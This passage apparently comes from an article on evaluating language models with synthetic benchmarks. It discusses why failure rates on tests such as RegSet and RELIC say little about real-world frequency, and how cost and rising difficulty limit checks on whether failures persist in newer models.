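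| It is common in use | No | No | Yes, if the sample is representative |
| It persists in newer models | Only if they take the test, preferably with new items | Only if they take the test, preferably with new tasks | Only if they take the test, preferably with recent requests |

How often a failure appears in a synthetic test depends on how the test examples were generated. Hard expressions made up 3% of RegSet's Exploration test and all of Hard RegSet because of how the experimenters selected them. Neither figure measures how often people give comparable instructions, which would require a representative sample of real requests. To study missing requirements, researchers would also have to ask the people who wrote the requests what they wanted, because the text alone may not reveal it.

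Money partly limits how well researchers can check whether a failure persists. Generating new grammars costs almost nothing, but Petty and colleagues spent about $15,000 running OpenAI's models on RELIC. To save money, they gave o3 at most two matching and two non-matching strings of each length per grammar, instead of ten. Once models do well on a test, its designers can lengthen the strings or enlarge the grammars, but comparing newer models with older ones then requires running the older models on the harder version too.
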